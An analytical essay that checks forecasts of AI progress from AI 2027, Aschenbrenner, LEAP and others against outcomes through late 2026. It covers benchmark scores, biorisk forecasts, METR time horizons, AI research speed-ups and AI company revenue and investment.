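Readers have disputed the size of this error. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from October 2025, credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% at the end of September and concludes that the scenario was about a month late. Claude reached that score by making many attempts in parallel and selecting one. A commenter objected that a score obtained this way might not count, and calculated that even if it did, scores had risen by about 2 points a month, not the 3 the scenario implied.

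The commenter's scepticism now looks justified. The record on single attempts was still 80.9% at the end of December. Even if "mid-2025" means the end of August, the forecast was at least four months too early. The AI Futures Project itself calls the progress surprisingly slow.

AI 2027 did better on OSWorld, where it forecast 65% by the same date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% at the end of September, and a system built on GPT-5 scored 70% a few days later, so the forecast was about a month too early. Both results are from a revised version of the test. It is unclear whether the revision made the test easier, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 28% to 36% between the versions, while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%.

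### LEAP on LiveCodeBench Pro

LEAP's experts made the opposite error on LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder coding test. It takes problems from programming contests and keeps adding new ones, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the test in 2025, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP expert forecast in late 2025 that the best score on the hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a recent set, about five years earlier than forecast, and the LEAP question will resolve at 33% or higher.

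However, a reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them (33%). The four best earlier models had each solved one (7%), but together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number of problems solved by any model from three to five, a much smaller advance than the jump from 7% to 33% suggests.

Luck could explain some of the result but probably not most of it. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem has about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15. The chance that at least one of several models does this is higher, but the LEAP question was about the best score, so panellists should have allowed for that.

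They also had a recent warning, because in September 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved all 12 problems at the finals of the ICPC, a leading university programming contest, though it needed nine submissions for the hardest. Later results suggest that 14% was much too low. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on LiveCodeBench Pro as a whole, and the best solved 83.8% of the problems with a single attempt at each. The paper's own system scored 535 out of 600 on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics problems, while the best human contestant scored 498.

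### OpenAI's risk levels

Respondents to the AI Digest survey also forecast whether OpenAI would report higher levels of risk. Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical on four kinds of risk, before accounting for safeguards. The table includes the logarithmic score of each median forecast.

| Risk | Increase | Median probability | Outcome | Log score |
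|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | −0.51 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | −0.43 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | −1.20 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The average Brier score for the three questions with an outcome is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to show that respondents were poor at this kind of forecast, but respondents clearly did worse on them than on benchmarks.

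Under the survey's wording, a model could reach the high level on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in two ways. It could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or it could give "meaningfully improved assistance" that let someone with basic training create a known one. Many respondents doubted that models would help create new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also expected models to be of little help to beginners, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met the second condition. Metaculus users had given a 25% chance of a model reaching the high level, though only eight people forecast on that question.

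Resolving this question as "yes" involves some judgement. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with one that has a category for biological and chemical capabilities only, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved. A risk level is also partly a company's decision about how cautiously to treat its own model. Several respondents expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a higher level, and overestimated its reluctance to do so. AI 2027 had described a model in late 2025 that could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons. The AI Futures Project considers this on track because both OpenAI and Anthropic raised their biological risk levels.

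### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

Biosecurity specialists underestimated AI by more than the survey's respondents did. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030. In April 2025, a few months after they answered, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that o3 already matched that team, so the typical forecast was at least five and a half years too late.

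The test is hard even for specialists. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while o3 scored 43.8%. The institute thinks AI had probably also passed another of the study's thresholds, on long written questions about biological threats.

The late date mattered because participants considered the milestone dangerous. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, found that experts would lower the 1.5% estimate to 0.4% if AI companies adopted safeguards and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their orders.

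Written tests are only indirect evidence of that danger, and when forecasters predicted how much language models would help with laboratory work, they erred in the other direction. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known.

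| Novices who complete all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the groups were about equal in size, roughly five people succeeded without language models and four with them. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but they are hard to reconcile with a success rate of 27%. The virologists did worst, despite knowing the most about the work.

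The trial is also relevant to OpenAI's risk level, which depends on whether a model helps beginners. It suggests that respondents who doubted that models would help beginners had a better case than the survey question's outcome implies. It doesn't contradict the higher rating, because the novices used models from mid-2025 and GPT-5.2 came out later. After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with language models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026.

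### Why the one-year forecasts were more accurate

The four percentage scores rose by 26 to 48 points in 2025, so the usual advantage of a shorter horizon, that scores have less time to move, cannot be the main reason for the one-year forecasts' accuracy. After the XPT's participants began forecasting, the MATH record took more than two years to rise by about 44 points, and the median AI expert in the XPT predicted about two-thirds of that rise. The median AI Digest respondent predicted 57% of the rise on Cybench, 74% on OSWorld, 94% on RE-Bench and 98% on FrontierMath, and overestimated the rise on SWE-bench Verified by 27%.

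A better explanation is that fewer new methods can appear within a year. XPT participants would have had to foresee models trained to reason at length, which were still about two years away. Most AI Digest respondents answered after o3's results had shown what such models could do. The FrontierMath forecasts show how much this mattered. Similar people forecast the same benchmark result weeks apart, before and after the o3 announcement, and the error fell from about 30 points to about 10. The one-year forecast made before o3 missed by almost as much as Hypermind's one-year forecast for MATH in 2021, which was off by 38 points.

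The choice of forecasters probably mattered too. AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly, which it did. LEAP's experts also forecast only about a year ahead on LiveCodeBench Pro, but GPT-5.2 passed their median forecast within weeks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, but the experts did better on the AI benchmarks. Familiarity with AI may therefore matter more on such questions than general forecasting skill. AI Digest didn't ask for three-year forecasts, so its survey can't separate the effect of the horizon from the effect of who answered.

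Respondents also had recent scores to start from, though some were out of date. The biosecurity experts had no trend to extend and could not know how close existing models already were to the teams of virologists, because the institute made that comparison only after the experts had given their forecasts.

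## Longer coding tasks and the automation of AI research

Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 treat the automation of AI research as the most important milestone, because their dates for superintelligence depend on it. The main evidence on how close this automation is comes from METR's time horizons and from measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers.

### What a time horizon measures

METR pays professionals to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is shorter because agents are more reliable on short tasks.

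METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, and agents usually finish them much faster.

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. The people whose times are used to measure the tasks are also new to the code, like a new hire or a freelancer, so they need longer than someone who already knows it. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

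### Forecasts of the horizon

In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80% horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median was only about 10% higher than that, with almost eight months of the year left.

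Each forecast implies a doubling time:

d = t / log₂(h₁ / h₀)

Here *h₀* is the horizon at the time of the forecast, *h₁* is the horizon predicted for the end of 2026, and *t* is the time between them. The experts expected the horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 8.4 months, which is 1.18 doublings, or one every 7.1 months.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Success rate | Starting horizon | Forecast | Implied doubling time |
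|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP public, April–May 2026 | 80% | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 8.4 months |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 80% | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 80% | 1.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% | About 5 hours | 24 hours | 5.1 months |
| Cotra, March 2026 | 50% | About 12 hours | Over 100 hours | Under 3.3 months |

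METR also originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, so the experts' median matches the long-run trend. But the trend had been faster for some time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In early April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and that Lifland had cut his to 4.5. At those two rates, the 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to between 5.5 and 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

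There was a reasonable argument for expecting a slowdown. The essay *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because companies would by then already be using a sizeable fraction of their computing power for reinforcement learning and could no longer increase that share so quickly. Greenblatt had also seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but they did not hold up. Such progress might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, and GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that.

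LEAP's longer-range answers are harder to defend. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster's date was 2028 and the public's was 2037. At the seven-month doubling time in the experts' 2026 forecast, the horizon would pass eight hours in September 2027. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they did not check their two answers against each other.

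Cotra, who later joined METR, was less cautious but still raised her forecast within two months. On 14 January 2026 her median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, half her median with ten months of the year left. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours.

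The evidence for such a large revision was thin. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra also had evidence from outside the test. Agents had written a C compiler and converted a large game to run on another system. These projects would take one person weeks or months, although people had specified them unusually precisely.

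### AI 2027's two curves

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared METR's 80% horizons with AI 2027. Horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph the group had originally shared.

AI Futures Project explains that the graph contained an error. Its curve rose faster than the model's trajectory for a superhuman coder in March 2027, the date in the scenario. The fair grade is 0.66 for the curve readers saw and 1.04 for the model at the scenario's speed. Most of the model's simulations reached a superhuman coder later than March 2027, so progress on this measure was probably ahead of what AI Futures Project expected.

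The good grade might not last, because the predicted trajectory gets steeper. It puts the 80% horizon at about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, so the horizon would have to double 5.3 times in under eight months, or about every six weeks, to match the prediction.

### The limits of the measurements

METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra's January median was already above that limit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every set of assumptions it tested about how long people need for the tasks. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.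 Forecasts of the doubling time are therefore easier to grade than forecasts of the horizon in hours.

In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

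*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, gives a rough idea of how far the old measure might have risen. It extrapolates METR's horizons using scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September. That is nearly eight times the LEAP experts' forecast for December. Nobody measured the 26.7-hour figure directly, and Naam presents it in order to argue against it. But even if it were several times too high, the experts' forecast would still be too low.

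### Trials and surveys of uplift

AI's ability to complete longer coding tasks matters to AI research only if it makes researchers faster. AI 2027 depicted AI companies improving their algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 as they could without AI's help.

The first good evidence, however, suggested that AI tools slowed developers down. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects and could use AI for only some tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, according to a chart from the study on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

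The setting was unfavourable to AI. Developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had more than a million lines of code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence of how AI would affect a researcher writing a new experiment from scratch. But the developers mistakenly believed that AI had sped them up, which is a reason for caution about all later surveys that rely on self-reported speed-ups.

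METR repeated the study with newer tools and estimated that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. In its February 2026 update, METR called the estimate a likely lower bound because developers who expected AI to help a lot were reluctant to take part or to submit tasks that they might have to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. In one survey, the median reported speed-up in coding was twofold, and in an April 2026 survey the average was fourfold. By the autumn, informal reports put the uplift from internal models at about twelvefold. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and criticised its framing, small sample and coarse questions.

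People can also judge their speed correctly but misjudge its value. METR asked about speed and value separately in its May 2026 survey of AI use, because someone may use AI to do many quick tasks that were not worth doing before.

Developers in METR's trial thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed but were really working at 0.84 times, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimate by the same factor, the corrected figures are 1.3, then 2.7, then 8. A constant bias cannot explain that rise, although the three figures come from different questions and the staff's enthusiasm may have grown too.

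### From more code to faster research

Anthropic also reported that its staff were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026. In a July note for METR, the researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out what this meant for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that code and other work contribute to research in a standard economic model called Cobb–Douglas. The uplift is then the square root of the increase in code:

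8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that more code can partly substitute for other research work. If it cannot, even instantaneous coding would at most double researchers' output, because they spent half their time on other things. They would then have no use for eight times as much code. A reader of Kwa's post suggested that teams might be testing more ideas because testing had become easier, without finding good ones any more often. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa, and Anthropic said that AI's overall effect on its research and development was well short of a doubling.

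### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By November 2026 METR had better evidence, from a small team that spent eleven weeks between August and October studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

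The estimate in the public report comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays two explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

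Readers cannot check the most important part of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Comparing METR's result with AI 2027's 1.9 takes another step, because 1.9 refers to algorithms alone. If 80% of a doubling is due to AI, AI multiplies the overall pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Suppose that better algorithms and more training compute normally contribute equally to progress, as in Aschenbrenner's growth rates, and that AI speeds up only the algorithms. Then

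overall speed-up from AI = ½ + ½ × *s*

where *s* is the uplift to algorithms. The table applies this to three versions of METR's estimate, assuming in each that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration.

| Basis | Pace relative to the past | Speed-up from AI | Uplift to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| METR's main conclusion | 2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
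| Highest figure that would not surprise METR | 3 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

AI 2027's forecast was therefore probably too low for Anthropic, though it may be slightly too high if the 1.4 figure is more accurate. Early in 2026, the scenario's creators graded uplift as behind schedule, but their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the acceleration METR found is five months ahead of AI 2027.

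*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That range matches the lowest row of the table but is well below METR's main conclusion.

In a 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters had estimated the chance of a larger, threefold acceleration, in which two years of progress would match the growth in effective compute from 2018 to 2024 at some point before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. One company's doubling over one year makes 8% look low, though it doesn't settle the question.

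Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its data. In an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The factor mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She judged from METR's findings that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had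 met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

### Aschenbrenner's researcher by 2027

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that AI might be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. That deadline has not passed, so the forecast can't yet be counted as wrong. If the deadline is the end of 2027, almost 13 months remain.

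His slower path to superintelligence, on which AI speeds up researchers' work by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027, already looks too slow. Cotra works backwards from METR's result. She reasons that algorithms must improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as their labour, their labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she settles on roughly 10. Squaring the table's lowest uplift, 1.6, in the same way gives 2.6, which is still above the 1.5 to 2 of the slower path.

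Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research AI leads has risen just as steeply. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027 and may come close to doing all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data, even monthly data, is a weak basis for predicting progress on the last and probably hardest part of the work.

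OpenAI has publicly committed to dates for automating AI research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, by the company's count, its agents already do three days' work for every day its researchers do.

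The case against Aschenbrenner's claim comes largely from OpenAI's own figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. Those failures are a problem for his claim because they concern engineering, which should be the easier half of it.

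Naam argues that such data refute the forecasts based on METR's horizons. His ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for real research tasks inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Extrapolating METR's results for the same models gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict.

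The 80% horizon probably exaggerates the gap. One objection to Naam's essay is that some real tasks are impossible for the agent, perhaps because it lacks access to a file. If 15% of tasks are like that, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon should be around two hours or more, at least ten times 12 minutes. Even so, agents that fail at half of all afternoon-long tasks need close supervision, as an employee with that record would.

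Anthropic may be further ahead, but it has published less data of this kind, and outside tests give little reason to think its models can work unsupervised. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's best, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

How far AI has met Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on what counts as doing a researcher's work. AI now does a large part of the coding and can run well-defined experiments that used to take people days, which is more than most forecasters expected in 2024. Lifland and colleagues use a stricter definition, which AI meets only when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using AI. No company appears close to that point, since people still choose the research questions and judge the results. Yet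 in November every forecaster in the update predicted that AI would probably meet this definition in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows it down. In August the most optimistic of them, Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance that it would do so before 2029.

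## Revenue, investment and computing power

Automating AI research would take a lot of computing power, and companies can keep buying it only while customers or investors pay. Forecasts based on computing power therefore depend on assumptions about revenue and investment, and Aschenbrenner stated his explicitly enough that they can be checked.

Most revenue forecasts for AI companies concern annualised revenue, or the run rate, which is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that earned $2 billion in December has a run rate of $24 billion, even if it earned only $15 billion over the whole year.

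### Revenue at the end of 2025

The median respondent to AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined revenue run rate of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, which is 1.9 times the forecast, or 0.28 orders of magnitude higher. Epoch AI considered this the survey's most striking result, because the respondents probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else.

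Some respondents may have forecast total revenue for the year by mistake, but this probably explains little of the error. The survey gave them an annualised figure to start from, so anyone who multiplied it by a growth rate got an annualised forecast. Of the 33 respondents who explained their answers, nine referred to annualised revenue and only two clearly meant total revenue for the year.

The starting figure of $4.7 billion was a bigger problem, because it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 rather than December. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, with $5.5 billion from OpenAI and $0.9 billion from Anthropic. The table applies several growth rates to both starting figures.

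| Growth in 2025 | From $4.7 billion | From $6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $9.4 billion | $12.8 billion |
| 3 times | $14.1 billion | $19.2 billion |
| 3.4 times (implied by the median forecast) | $16.0 billion | $21.8 billion |
| 4 times (Aschenbrenner's rate) | $18.8 billion | $25.6 billion |
| 4.75 times (actual) | $22.3 billion | $30.4 billion |

If the median respondent had applied the same growth rate to the right starting figure, the forecast would have been $21.8 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about half the error, measured in orders of magnitude, and the low growth rate accounts for the rest. In many of the written explanations, respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year.

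Aschenbrenner's rate, a doubling every six months, would have come closest, at 16% too low, though he didn't forecast this total.

The growth rate most respondents predicted was about right for OpenAI and far too low for Anthropic. OpenAI's run rate was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, 3.6 times its level a year earlier. That leaves about $10 billion for Anthropic and xAI, up from roughly $1 billion the year before. AI 2027 had forecast $18 billion for its fictional leading company, only 10% below OpenAI's figure. AI 2027 was published in April 2025, so it had newer revenue figures and less of the year left to predict.

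Cotra had forecast about $17 billion in the survey. In her review, she first suspected she had misread the question, because the three companies' total revenue for 2025 was about $17 billion. She then concluded that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate. She notes that being too optimistic about benchmarks and too pessimistic about revenue is the opposite of the usual complaint about AI forecasters.

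### Aschenbrenner's $100 billion

In his best-known revenue forecast, Aschenbrenner expected that by mid-2026 "a big tech company", such as Google, Microsoft or Meta, would reach a run rate of $100 billion from AI products and from selling access to models.

Microsoft is the best test of that wording because it publishes a figure for its AI business. It reported a run rate of $13 billion in January 2025, slightly ahead of the $10 billion from which Aschenbrenner extrapolated. The run rate passed $37 billion in the quarter ending in March 2026, up 123% in a year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Fueling Microsoft’s Growth. Can It Sustain the Costs?* (2026). If growth continued at that pace, it was about $45 billion by the end of June, when the forecast was $100 billion, 2.2 times as much. Microsoft would then reach $100 billion in the middle of 2027, a year late. Aschenbrenner's starting point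 was fine, but he expected Microsoft's AI revenue to grow fourfold each year, and it grew 2.2 to 2.3 times.

One of Aschenbrenner's examples shows where he was too optimistic. Microsoft Office had about 350 million paid subscribers, and he asked whether a third of them might pay $100 a month for an AI add-on, which would bring in about $140 billion a year. By mid-2026, Microsoft had sold just over 30 million seats of its AI assistant for Office, according to *Microsoft Earnings Up 18 Percent to $90 Billion* (2026), or about a quarter of the number in his example. He had named slow adoption as a big uncertainty in a footnote, since companies must do a lot of tedious work to fit a new tool into their routines.

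Headline figures for cloud revenue don't show that he was right, because they include ordinary storage and computing that have nothing to do with AI. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that revenue from Azure, its cloud platform, had passed $100 billion for the fiscal year. Moyo (2026) reports in *Azure cracks $100bn as AI boosts Microsoft cloud* that Google Cloud earned $24.8 billion in the second quarter, an annual rate of $99 billion.

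Anthropic came closer to $100 billion than any technology giant's reported AI business. Its run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026), and reached about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). These figures agree with the company's accounts, which show third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, equivalent to $67 billion a year, according to Wheatley's *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (2026).

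| Whose revenue | Level around mid-2026 | Error in the $100 billion forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One technology giant's AI business | Microsoft, about $45 billion | Too high by a factor of 2.2 |
| Any one AI company | Anthropic, $65 billion in July | Too high by a factor of 1.5 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | Over $105 billion in July and August | About right |
| One company's entire cloud business | Azure, over $100 billion | About right, but mostly a different quantity |

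The combined figure uses OpenAI's August revenue run rate, which was above $40 billion and about double its level at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026).

The top row is the fair way to judge Aschenbrenner's forecast, because it matches what he wrote. But the growth rate he forecast fit the AI developers well. Their combined revenue rose from $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to nearly $120 billion in the third quarter of 2026, doubling about every five months. He expected established companies to earn the money by adding AI to products they already sold, but much of it went to a company that had less than $1 billion in revenue at the start of 2025.

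The grades also depend on how companies record revenue, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's models, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Its run rate in September 2026 was therefore about $50 billion by its own method and $70 billion by Anthropic's. Newspapers had reported the higher number without explaining the difference.

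### Cotra's forecast for December 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the same three companies' combined run rate for December 2026. Her median was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is 3.6 times her figure for December 2025, and a fivefold increase would be about $153 billion.

December's revenue is not yet known, but Cotra's median will almost certainly be too low. Anthropic's $81 billion in October and OpenAI's $50 billion in September add up to $131 billion, without xAI. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. If it does and Anthropic doesn't grow, the total will be $151 billion, and Cotra's median will be too low by a factor of 1.4.

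Counting Anthropic's revenue by OpenAI's method would reduce the error. If partner sales inflate Anthropic's figure by the same proportion as they would inflate OpenAI's, its $81 billion would become $58 billion. Adding OpenAI's $70 billion would give a total of $128 billion, which is 16% above the median and well inside Cotra's range.

### Investment and chips

Aschenbrenner underestimated investment in AI. He forecast global investment of about $150 billion in 2024 and $500 billion in 2026, slightly less than doubling each year. By mid-2025 the forecast already looked sound, since Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone were planning about $320 billion of capital spending that year.

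The same four companies plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). They would have spent some of that without AI. Aschenbrenner's numbers suggest that the four spent around $180 billion in 2024, including $80 billion to $130 billion unrelated to the AI boom. Subtracting $130 billion from the 2026 total leaves about $610 billion for AI, without counting any other company or government. His forecast was therefore probably too low by a factor of at least 1.2. It would be too high only if the four companies' ordinary spending had nearly doubled to $240 billion and nobody else had invested anything.

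Aschenbrenner also predicted Nvidia's revenue more accurately than stock analysts did. In a footnote, he mocked them for expecting only $120 billion to $130 billion in 2025, and said revenue would obviously exceed $200 billion. The investor Tunguz later put the company's annual revenue at $215 billion. The analysts were too low by a factor of about 1.7, although they follow the company professionally and were forecasting only a year and a half ahead.

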